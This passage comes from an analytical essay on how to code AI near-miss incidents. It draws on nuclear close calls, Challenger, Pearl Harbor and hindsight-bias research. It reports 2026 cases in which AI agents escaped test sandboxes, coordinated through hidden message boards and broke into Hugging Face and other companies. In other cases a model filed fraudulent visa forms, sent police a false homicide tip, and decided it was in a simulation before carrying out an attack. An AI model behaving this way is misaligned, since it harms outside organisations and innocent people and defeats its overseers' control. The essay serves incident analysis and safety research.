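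The two accounts of closeness explain much of this disagreement. On the counterfactual account, removing a passer-by who happened to be near the off switch is a small change, while removing a safeguard that engineers built is a large one. Atherton and McGregor's rule follows that intuition. On the probabilistic account, closeness depends only on how often the safeguard would fail, not on who provided it. A built-in shutdown that works half the time leaves far more danger than a worker who always stands by the switch.

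For forecasting, coders shouldn't label an incident a near miss, or rule it out as one, just because a safeguard worked. The Goldsboro bomb was a near miss if its last switch had a substantial chance of failing when the aircraft broke up, and Jones gave a reason to think it did. The bungee jump wasn't a near miss, because the cord almost never fails. When nobody knows the failure rate, coders could at least record that the safeguard activated and what other safeguards, if any, remained.

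### The dispute over nuclear close calls

Scholars of nuclear weapons disagree about the same question on a larger scale. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He was right, and many popular accounts describe him as the man who saved the world.

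*"On the Brink" – Really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviews about three dozen crises and technical incidents and finds that the world came much less close to nuclear war than accounts of close calls suggest. Tertrais attributes the absence of nuclear use since 1945 to human prudence and to the procedures that guard the weapons. On that reasoning, Petrov was one of several safeguards. His superiors could have waited for ground radar to confirm the launch, and the Soviet leaders would still have had to decide to retaliate.

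Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* that luck contributed to some of these outcomes, and that leaving it out makes people overconfident about controlling the next crisis. If a different officer might have passed the warning on, the good outcome depended partly on who was on duty. Someone who takes this view can also question whether the later barriers were independent. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very tense. That tension could have made everyone in the chain of command more likely to believe a warning, much as the glare affected both the camera and the driver.

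The fact that no nuclear war followed does not settle the dispute. Suppose there have been 30 genuine close calls, each with the same chance of leading to war.

| Chance of war per close call | Chance of surviving all 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 4% |

Survival is strong evidence against a 10% chance of war per close call, but it barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. Over the next 30 close calls, a 1% chance each time would add up to a 26% chance of war, compared with 3% if the chance were 0.1%. To choose between the two figures, historians have to study the barriers to war in each case, and much of that evidence is secret or lost.

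When evidence is this thin, judgements depend heavily on prior beliefs. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, studied how experts on world politics respond to claims that history almost took a different course. They tended to reject a close call if it threatened their preferred explanation of the past, a defence Tetlock calls "I was not almost wrong". When their forecasts had failed, they were more willing to accept that the predicted outcome had nearly occurred ("I was almost right"). Both tendencies were stronger among experts who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

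People who code AI incidents may well do the same. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe can find a small change that would have made almost any failure disastrous, and someone who thinks the risk is exaggerated can find another barrier that would have held. This needn't be irrational, since an analyst with good evidence that a type of barrier works should be harder to persuade that an event was close. But a coder whose standard changes with the conclusion may be biased. A project could check for this by asking coders for their views on AI risk before they start, then testing whether those views predict their labels for the same files.

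### How imagined harm grows

To judge how large the harm could have been, the coder also has to imagine further consequences and decide where the chain stops. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller, recommends deliberately extending it. In *Reimagining History* (2017), a report for the insurance market Lloyd's of London, Woo and colleagues ask how past events could have turned out worse. Psychologists call such thoughts downward counterfactuals. After something bad happens, most people more naturally think of upward counterfactuals, which are about how things could have gone better.

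Each added step tends to increase the imagined harm and reduce its probability. A car that runs a red light might have a 1 in 10 chance of killing a pedestrian. There might be a 1 in 100 chance that it also hits a bus and kills ten passengers, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bus then falls from a bridge onto a train and kills 200 more people. The worst case has grown from one death to 211. But the expected number of deaths is

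$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 + 0.0001 \times 200 = 0.22$$

and the train accounts for less than a tenth of it. If a coder records only the worst case, the severity rating will depend mainly on how long the coder kept imagining.

People also tend to overestimate the probability of a long chain of events. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that many people rate a detailed scenario as more probable than a simpler one that includes it, although it can't be. A coder might think each of five steps was 70% likely and feel that the whole story was plausible. If all five steps must happen, and each 70% assumes that the earlier steps happened, the probability of the story is $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

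But coders who stop early can miss most of the expected harm, because sometimes the harm grows faster than the probability falls. If an entire fleet of cars shares the fault, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths would add 0.5 expected deaths, more than all the other possibilities in the example combined, and coders who stopped at the pedestrian would leave it out.

The best argument for Woo's method is that the historical record contains only one of the ways events could have gone, so an insurer who prepares only for disasters that have happened will overlook many that could. In December 1994, militants seized an Air France airliner in Algiers, and French commandos stormed it in Marseille. Investigators suspected that the hijackers had meant to crash it in Paris or blow it up over the city. Anyone doing a downward search, which means asking how a past event could have been worse, would have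 thought of an airliner used as a weapon, almost seven years before the attacks of September 2001.

Many false alarms are acceptable in a search for overlooked dangers because someone will examine each idea before acting on it. Fewer are acceptable in an incident database because users count the labels and assume they mean the same thing each time. Woo's method is therefore a good way to find scenarios that deserve an estimate, but the scenario alone doesn't justify a near-miss label. The coder should write down each step with a rough probability, so that a reader can see whether a severe rating comes from the failure itself or from an event that might have followed several steps later.

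### Asking what would otherwise have happened

*Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) shows how much an estimate can change when reviewers have to work out fully what would have happened otherwise. In the study, 14 experienced physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals and rated 22.7% of them as at least possibly preventable with the best care. Similar ratings had contributed to widely quoted claims about how many Americans die from medical errors.

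Hayward and Hofer also asked physicians how likely the patients were to have survived with the best possible care. The physicians estimated that about 6% would have left hospital alive, and that only about 0.5% would have lived another three months in good cognitive health. Many of the patients were already so ill that avoiding the error would have changed little.

The fall from 22.7% to 0.5% is only partly due to the change of question. "At least possibly preventable" is a broad category, and Hayward and Hofer also adjusted the lowest figure because a few high ratings can pull up an average. Agreement between the physicians was also poor, with a reliability of 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they had the same medical records throughout, and much of the difference came from having to consider what would have happened to the patient otherwise.

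Near-miss coders have the reverse of the physicians' task, because they ask whether harm would still have been avoided without the rescue, not whether a death would still have occurred without the error. If the bank employee had not stopped a transfer to a voice-cloning scammer, for example, the bank's fraud checks might have blocked it an hour later. Coders asked "Could this have caused harm?" will often say yes, because the question sets a low bar, much like "possibly preventable". Asking "If this safeguard had failed, what would probably have happened next?" should produce fewer positive answers. The hospital study can't show how many fewer, because its patients often had other illnesses that were fatal, and AI incidents have no obvious equivalent.

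### Twenty visa applications

The 20 unprocessed visa applications that an Anthropic model filed in 2026 are a useful test because everyone agrees that little harm resulted and the potential harm is unclear. According to a State Department official cited by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August through a public form for non-immigrant visas. The official also said that nobody had hacked or compromised the department's systems.

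A coder first has to say what the event was a near miss for. Hoefer describes federal guidance from October 2026 that defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident without becoming one. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks much like a control incident. If so, the model did cross a boundary, but the event could still be a near miss for some harm outside the company.

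The most alarming possibility is that the government would issue a visa to someone who doesn't exist. This was remote on the counterfactual account. Completing the form would have been a small change, but an applicant normally also has to pay a fee and attend an interview at a consulate, and a language model can't attend one in person. The possibility was also remote on the probabilistic account, because a visa would have required several later checks to fail, including the interview.

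Other harms were closer but smaller. Officials could have wasted time on the applications. If the model had entered a real person's details, a false application could have complicated that person's later dealings with the department. The table applies both accounts to these harms and to the more serious possibility that a great many agents do the same thing.

| Possible harm | Counterfactual account | Probabilistic account |
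|---|---|---|
| The government issues a visa to a fictitious person | Far, since several large changes are necessary | Very unlikely |
| Officials waste time on false applications | Close, since someone only had to open them | Fairly likely, but the harm is small |
| A real person has a false application on file | Depends on whose details the model entered | Unknown |
| Thousands of applications disrupt the visa system | Far, since 20 would have to become thousands | Depends on how many agents share the behaviour |

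Filling in the rows with unknown answers requires facts that may not become public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organizations involved and withholds some details about each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable precaution, but a coder would need to know about those weaknesses to judge how close the harm came.

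The public account doesn't explain why the department processed none of the applications, and the reason would affect the label. If an official or the department's software rejected them, an independent safeguard stopped the event. If they failed because the model left them incomplete, only the model's own poor work stopped it, and that barrier would disappear as models improved. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that this was not one of Anthropic's most advanced models, so a stronger one might already have completed the form.

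Cross also leaves open whether the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. The answer affects how often the behaviour could happen more than how close the harm was. If the page failed, the behaviour needed a technical fault to trigger it, but if the model closed a working page, the same thing could happen on any run.

The 20 applications that produced no visas are weak evidence of safety, so confidence that no visa was close to being issued comes almost entirely from knowing how visas work. If each application was a separate test, the same reasoning as for the chemical tank's 100 escapes would put the chance of the department processing such an application below about 14%. But the 19 applications in August may well have had the same gaps and gone through the same check. If August counts as one test and May as another, the limit is 78%, which rules out very little.

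The public descriptions of the event's seriousness don't give a coder an estimate of what might have happened either. Anthropic judged that the cases in its report were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and had "minimal real-world impact", which describes what happened afterwards. According to Curi and colleagues, the White House task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, which describes how wrong the conduct was.

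On the available facts, the visa case is at most a near miss for minor harm, and a hazard for anything larger. Another event in the same disclosures probably came closer to hurting someone. In July an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police through an online form. A visa applicant has to prove things, whereas a tip line exists so that detectives can act on unproven information. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and the police learned the truth in early October. For more than two months, an innocent person's main protection from the false tip was whatever checking the detectives chose to do.

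## Whether the danger could have been recognized at the time

Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent the police a false homicide tip. A critic who says the company "should have known" in July might mean that an employee saw the tip and ignored it, or only that evidence of it was in a log nobody had opened. The first accusation is far more serious, and a coder needs different evidence for each.

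### Four meanings of "should have known"

Suppose again that a self-driving car runs a red light because low sun blinds its camera. The strongest accusation is that someone recognized the danger beforehand. For example, an engineer might have written to her manager that the camera would miss red lights at sunset and that this could kill somebody.

Even if nobody wrote such a message or noticed the danger, it was still recognizable if a competent person had enough information to see it. The engineer, for example, had test results showing that the camera failed in low sun, but she filed them without thinking about traffic lights.

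Sometimes the information exists, but no one person has enough of it to recognize the danger. For example, the camera team may know that the camera works poorly in low sun, and the route planners may know that the cars head west along a busy street at sunset, but neither team has seen the other's files. Or the camera's manufacturer may know about the fault and keep it private.

The last possibility is that the danger could have been recognized only with later knowledge. Perhaps the camera fails because its lens coating degrades after two years. If no car was that old at the time, even someone who had read every file in the company could not have known about the problem.

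A coder also has to decide how specifically to describe the danger, because people could always have recognized that software might have faults, but never which pedestrian would be in danger on which day. The most useful description is one that somebody could have acted on. For example, knowing that "these cars may run red lights when the sun is low" is enough to keep them off the road at sunset.

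### Whose information counts

The company operating the cars may have reports of hard braking at sunset, while the software's developer has the test results. The regulator may have only a permit application, and the public may have nothing. The danger could then be recognizable only to the developer, so coders should record whose information a label is based on. A coder needs the developer's information to judge whether the developer should have acted, but the regulator's file matters more for judging whether the state could have stepped in.

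"Available" information has to include what a party could have found with reasonable effort. Otherwise a company could make any danger unrecognizable by never looking for it. But a review in July 2026 shows how hard it is to say how much effort is reasonable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which searched 141,006 test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models had got into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found all three within a day of starting.

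For about three months, the evidence was in records that Anthropic could have searched. Reading them at one transcript a minute would have taken a person about 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work, but the speed of the review suggests that software did most of the searching. The information was available to anyone with a reason to run that search, and OpenAI's similar disclosure on 21 July gave Anthropic one. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

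### Ranking the evidence

Dated logs and internal messages are usually the best evidence, because they were created before the outcome was known. Only the messages show what people thought, though, since a log contains just what a machine recorded. Earlier test results are the next best evidence. They can show that a failure was possible, but the test conditions may have differed from those of the incident.

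Published warnings and forecasts have reliable dates, but they mostly concern a general type of failure. They are more useful for judging what a regulator or the public could have recognized, since those groups often had little other information. Interviews after the event are the weakest evidence because people's memories of what they expected tend to shift towards what actually happened. They may still be the only way to learn why somebody dismissed an alert.

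The best evidence also depends on the claim.

| Claim | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recognized the danger | A dated message that names it | An interview after the event |
| A competent person could have recognized it | Test results that the person had received | A published warning about similar systems |
| The information was scattered or private | Dated files, with records of who could open them | Later recollections of who told whom |
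| Only later knowledge reveals it | A thorough search of dated files that finds nothing | A company's statement that nobody could have known |

After OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, wrote to a reporter about having worked on this kind of risk at the company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the question had been what happens when models become good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure they use. A memo written during that work would be strong evidence that someone at OpenAI recognized the danger. Herbert-Voss's recollection is plausible but weaker evidence, because Herbert-Voss already knew about the breach and now runs a security company.

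### How the situation looked from inside

Even a good file of dated evidence can mislead a coder who reads in an hour what others experienced over weeks. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, discusses an airliner that hit a mountainside near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. After the crash, Boeing listed the instruments that would have shown the pilots they were turning the wrong way. Dekker replies that such a list proves only that the data were available. Whether the pilots could have observed them depends on what else they were doing and where they were looking.

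The investigators also concluded, from remarks made over more than half an hour of flight, that the crew had been in a hurry. Dekker argues that the remarks had little to do with each other until someone who knew about the crash put them together. A coder can do the same with an incident file by picking out five worrying emails from five months and reading them as one warning.

Dekker's alternative is to rebuild the situation as the participants saw it. The investigator first sets out the events in order, in the language of the people who did the work, and divides them into episodes. For each episode, the investigator works out what the situation looked like and how it was changing, then what people were trying to do, what they knew and what they were paying attention to. The investigator adds general descriptions such as "loss of situation awareness" last, and must link each one to specific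 evidence so that others can check it.

The method rests on the principle of local rationality, which holds that what people do makes sense to them at the time, because otherwise they wouldn't do it. This helps correct for hindsight, but the principle also applies to people who chose not to know. Suppose a manager cancels the camera's sunset test because a bad result would delay the launch. His decision makes sense to him, and an accurate reconstruction of what he knew will contain no evidence of danger because he prevented that evidence from being collected.

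Dekker has a partial answer, since asking about people's goals should reveal the pressure to launch. He also aims to explain accidents and prevent the next one, and an explanation doesn't have to excuse anyone. But a coder judging whether the danger was recognizable still has to decide whether to count the missing test result.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A coder with dated evidence of both the belief and the avoidance could treat the missing information as available. The manager would meet that test if he already suspected the camera, but an overworked engineer who never opened a log would not. For ordinary carelessness, the coder can ask whether competent people in the same field would normally have looked.

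### Earlier warnings and the missing count

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack on its Pacific fleet. In October 1941 American codebreakers translated a message asking the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. The message looked like a request for a target map after the attack on 7 December, but beforehand Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the intelligence pointed to Southeast Asia.

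Wohlstetter uses "signals" for the evidence that pointed to the attack and "noise" for everything else. Much of the noise was accurate, since Japan did attack Southeast Asia at almost the same time. The information was also scattered, and the commanders in Hawaii never received the October message. About an hour before the bombing, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Headquarters wanted confirmation because earlier reports of submarines had been false.

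To judge a warning like that, a coder has to know how many similar ones came to nothing. Suppose that 200 similar warnings preceded 2 serious events. An investigator who starts from the disasters finds a warning before both, but for the people who received the warnings, the chance that any one of them would lead to disaster was

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{2}{200} = 1\%$$

As Sandman pointed out about searches after accidents, nobody catalogues the other 198 warnings, which no accident followed. Finding an earlier warning therefore proves little until someone has counted those too. The 1% rate is also uncertain because it rests on only two events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

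A warning that indicates a 1% chance of disaster may still be worth acting on. If an inspection costs $10,000 and the disaster would cost $5 million, ignoring the warning has an expected cost of $50,000, so a competent person would inspect. That person has recognized a 1% danger, which is all the evidence supported. A coder who says the person should have seen the disaster coming is asking for much more confidence than the evidence justified.

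The coder also needs to know how often the event happens without a warning, because a warning that doesn't change the odds is uninformative. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how leaving out uneventful cases can hide a danger. Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The night before, engineers and managers had argued about whether cold was a problem. Looking only at flights with damaged seals made temperature seem less important, because the damage had occurred on a warm flight as well as on cold ones.

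The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights, including those with no damage. Seals were damaged on all 4 flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If the seven flights with damage had been distributed randomly among the 24, they would have included all four of the coldest about 0.3% of the time. NASA and its contractor already had these records, so they could have recognized the link with cold, although nobody had arranged the data to make it easy to see.

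In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why the earlier damage had not stopped the flights. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the next shuttle returned safely. Damage that had once been alarming came to seem normal, which Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. She rejects the popular story that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule.

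Vaughan's account is convincing about the organisation, but some people recognized the danger. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, wrote in a July 1985 memo that a seal failure could kill people, and he and his colleagues opposed the launch the night before. The memo is very strong evidence of recognition because it is dated and specifies the part, how it could fail and the consequence.

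### Alarm about harmless chatbots

A warning from the time can also be wrong about the danger. In June 2017, *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper by Facebook researchers, described chatbots that bargained with each other over books, hats and balls. When two bots trained by negotiating together, their messages drifted from English into strings of repeated words. The researchers changed the training to keep the language readable. By the end of July, news outlets were reporting that Facebook had panicked and shut down an AI that had invented its own language.

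Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. The bots could only propose ways to divide imaginary objects. Their drift from English also had an ordinary cause, since they earned points only for good deals and not for using good English.

A coder searching the 2017 news for evidence that the danger could have been recognized would find many articles expressing alarm about Facebook's bots, all with reliable dates. These articles show that people were afraid, but a warning counts as recognition only if it identifies a way the particular system could cause harm, as Boisjoly's memo did for the shuttle. The articles did not describe how Facebook's bots could cause harm.

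The danger in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face came from the agents' skill at hacking and their access to real systems. The agents had been leaving messages for each other, which could make the old story look prophetic, but they could write readable English. In the Facebook paper, some bots had learned to feign interest in an object they didn't want so that they could later give it up as a concession. That finding may matter more to forecasters than the strange language.

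### The breach of Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well the new models it was training could hack. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in unauthorized messaging.

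The table separates the danger that agents get out of the test environment ("escape") from the danger that they break into another organisation ("intrusion"). The dates up to 21 July come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. The later ones come from Anthropic, Mission Local (a San Francisco news site), Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), and Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such incidents.

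| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Recognizability |
|---|---|---|
| April | An early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped from a sealed-off system after a researcher dared it to try, according to KQED. | Escape was recognizable as a general danger, at least to Anthropic. |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. | Escape was recognizable to that team. Evidence about intrusion was scattered. |
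| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were exchanging messages and using an internal service to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. | Escape was recognizable to the responders, and intrusion was recognizable as a possibility. |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. They fixed the faults they knew about, and hacking tests resumed. | OpenAI recognized the compromise and thought it had fixed it. Intrusion was recognizable to anyone who also knew about May and June. |
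| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't know. | The evidence was in OpenAI's systems, but nobody had connected it. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data. | Evidence of who was responsible was scattered between the two companies. |
| 19–21 July | After a new alert, OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face already knew an attacker had taken. OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public. | Both companies recognized what had happened. |
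| 30 July–5 August | Anthropic disclosed its three incidents, and Meta disclosed one. | The public could see that intrusion was not unique to OpenAI. |
| 10 August | A California official told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting. | This is a legal judgement and says nothing about what anyone could have foreseen. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report. | The public could judge the signs from May and June. |
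| 18 September | Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. | The public learned of another early case. |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to judge. The responders had traced the alert to a hacking test, and agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems. That probably made the activity seem less alarming, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The responders also appear not to have known that agents had gained administrator access the day before, since OpenAI describes finding evidence of that only on 5 July. Dekker's method would require a coder to disregard the administrator access when judging the decision.

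Even so, the responders knew that agents with strong hacking skills were coordinating in a way nobody had intended. A competent security engineer could have seen that such agents might reach outside systems, and that pausing the test would be far less disruptive than a breach. On this evidence, the danger was recognizable, although few people would have called a breach likely.

The case that the danger could have been recognized is stronger for 7 July, when the tests restarted. By then responders had found a serious compromise, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. The fixes closed the routes the agents had used but didn't change their tendency to look for new ones when a task was blocked. Within days the agents had rebuilt their message board by another method. Nobody could have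 known in advance that they would, but their earlier behaviour gave good reason to ask whether they might.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July about the message board or how much the messaging mattered. Yet an internal team had seen it in May, and responders had traced it in June. The information was scattered within one company, which could have brought it together.

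Nobody could reasonably have predicted in June that Hugging Face would be the target. In May, agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials while looking for a file, and had created a repository on the site. OpenAI says the activity came from unrelated research and that it has no evidence connecting the repository to the July breach. A coder who knows about the breach will probably see the May activity as a rehearsal for it, but as with Uber's red lights, the resemblance became obvious only after the later event.

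OpenAI also had an unusually good chance of finding early signs, because it reviewed millions of past runs and used what it had learned from the breach to improve its search. It acknowledges that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. This admission deserves more weight than a denial would because it goes against the company's interest, but OpenAI adds that it has "the benefit of hindsight". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more strongly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

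To judge how seriously OpenAI's responders should have taken the June alert, a coder would need to know how many similar alerts they handled that month and how many were harmless. OpenAI also reports that, after the breach, it ran an automatic reviewer of a kind it uses in its products on some of the runs involved, and found that the reviewer would have flagged many dangerous actions. This is good evidence that OpenAI had the means to recognize the danger, but it would be stronger with a figure for how often the reviewer flags harmless runs, since staff soon learn to ignore a tool that does so constantly.

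Published warnings can show that a competent person knew what kind of protection a test like this needed, but not that the person knew OpenAI's protection would fail. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons, such as isolating any system that runs code, predate the incident. Both were written after the breach, but a coder can check their claims against forecasts and security guides dated before it.

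State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the breach had proved people like him right. His first AI safety bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, targeted dangers such as mass death and crippled infrastructure. The breach supports the part of his warning about losing control of AI systems, but it is weak evidence for the rest. Wiener was also running for Congress when he said this, and many other predictions about AI from 2024 have led to no interviews because no later event drew attention to them.

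It is still unclear whether anyone at OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out more. Responders investigated both alerts, which is evidence against this. But the main outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrated on how the agents behaved. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately given what it knew and when. The investigation covered 7 to 13 July according to Greenblatt, or 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, and neither period includes May.

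The public's position was different throughout. By 29 July, Fortune (2026) could date the attack but was still waiting for other key dates. Someone coding from public sources at the end of July would have had no reason to think that OpenAI had seen anything in May or June. A month later, the same coder would have had to change the judgement about OpenAI but not the one about the public.

### What other developers found

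*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) observes that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic's earliest case, from April, and Google's three, from May, all happened before the June alert. The information was scattered across the industry, but if the companies had found and published these cases at once, OpenAI's responders would have known that agents in hacking tests had already got into real companies.

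These cases would have been good evidence that a hacking test could lead to intrusions into real systems, but much weaker evidence that agents would defeat their containment. Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had accidentally left internet access open, and in some tests the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The agents mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to get out. Anthropic has an obvious interest in stressing this difference, but the difference is real.

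Early in its run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrote that if it was on the real internet, what it was about to do would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and carried on. The statement shows that anyone reading the transcript could have recognized the danger. It doesn't prove that anyone at the company did, as it would in an employee's email, and no person seems to have read the transcript until July.

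Anthropic's review also supplies the sort of count that is missing from most lists of warnings. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A danger that rare is easy to overlook in a single run, but developers do a great many runs. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such event in the next 10,000 would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 35\%$$

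Four of the six runs hit the same organisation in the same test, so they weren't really independent. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the figure to about 19%. Either number would have justified checking whether the test environment was sealed. By June, Anthropic had the records to estimate the risk, although from fewer runs.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. Willison describes an evaluation in late July by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, or about 16%. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and used only two challenges. Applying its rate to OpenAI's supposedly sealed tests would make the danger look far too obvious. Anthropic's rate might make it look too remote, because that rate covers many tests in which the agents had less reason to look for a way out.

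Google's disclosure shows that such evidence can stay private for months. According to a newspaper report that Willison quotes, Google knew about its May incidents in July but did not consider them serious enough to make public, because its model had stopped each time and harmed nobody. It confirmed them in September after the newspaper asked. During those two months, only Google, the testing company and any affected companies that Google had told could have used the incidents to judge the danger.

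## Ways to code past incidents without using later knowledge

A coder judging what OpenAI's responders could have recognized in June 2026 has since read about Google's May incidents, which were still secret at the time, and has to reason without that knowledge. The easiest ways to help coders do this rely on mental effort and mostly work badly. Controlling which documents coders see, and when, is more promising but takes far more work.

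### Warnings and other explanations

A project can warn its coders about hindsight bias, as the AI Incident Database does in its guide for editors. Such a warning does little, as did Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the ending. In the flood study by Kamin and Rachlinski, according to GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, 57% of participants who knew about the flood found the city negligent, compared with 56% of those who were also told to avoid hindsight bias.

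Asking people to explain other outcomes has worked better. In a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, reported in *Eliminating the hindsight bias*, clinicians read about a patient's symptoms and considered several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. They then learned which one was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been right. This group showed less hindsight bias, though Roese and Vohs report that the bias did not disappear.

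They think the method works because having to explain a different outcome makes people reconsider facts they had overlooked. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective. That is hard to reconcile with Guilbault and colleagues, who found that attempts to reduce the bias made no difference on average. But that average covers many kinds of attempt, and one of them may still work.

Listing more alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave 79 students a version of Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkha war. Most read who had won, and some then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

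| What the students did | Average probability they gave |
|---|---|
| Read no ending and rated one side's chances | 48% |
| Read the ending and rated the winner's chances | 58% |
| Read the ending, listed two alternatives and rated the winner's chances | 54% |
| Read the ending, listed ten alternatives and rated the winner's chances | 68% |

Students who had to find ten alternatives managed about nine on average and found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended otherwise. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a later study of a football game and the 2000 US presidential election, supports this. Listing twelve alternatives increased the bias there too, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

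The fall from 58% to 54% could be due to chance, so this experiment shows that a short list of alternatives is safer than a long one, but not that a short list helps. The evidence for asking for alternatives at all comes from studies like the one by Arkes and colleagues. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

When coding a near miss, a coder who has read that nobody was hurt should explain how the failure could have caused serious harm, and one who has read about a later disaster should explain how the failure could have ended harmlessly. Many coders know both facts, so the form should ask for one reason for each alternative, which takes a few minutes per file. Coders may invent a long chain of events and then find it convincing, so each reason should cite a fact in the file.

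### Withholding the outcome

An outcome can't influence coders who haven't read it. Some of the evidence for this influence comes from clinicopathological conferences, at which a physician works through a real case before a pathologist announces the diagnosis. *Hindsight* describes a 1988 study in which Dawson and colleagues interrupted eight of these conferences. Half the audience estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis before the announcement, and the other half afterwards. Those who had heard the diagnosis gave it a probability about 12 percentage points higher than those who hadn't. Henriksen and Kaplan add that the more experienced physicians showed the bias only in the easier cases.

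Withholding the outcome probably matters less when a case is clear. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, 191 clinicians rated the care in four invented cases. In three, they rated the care lower when the patient did badly. In the fourth, which the researchers wrote as an example of excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference.

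People who work with the coders can also reveal how an incident ended. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes a medical school course that kept the outcomes of real cases from the teachers as well as the students. An instructor who knows the diagnosis can easily steer a discussion towards it, and a supervisor who knows how an incident ended can do the same when answering coders' questions.

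Withholding the outcome fails if coders recognize the case. Many people who work on AI safety know what happened to Uber's self-driving test programme, even if the file omits it. A project can at least ask coders whether they recognized an incident and analyse the codes from those who did separately. Coders can also infer from the existence of a file that someone thought the failure was important, since people rarely compile one otherwise.

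### Revealing evidence in stages

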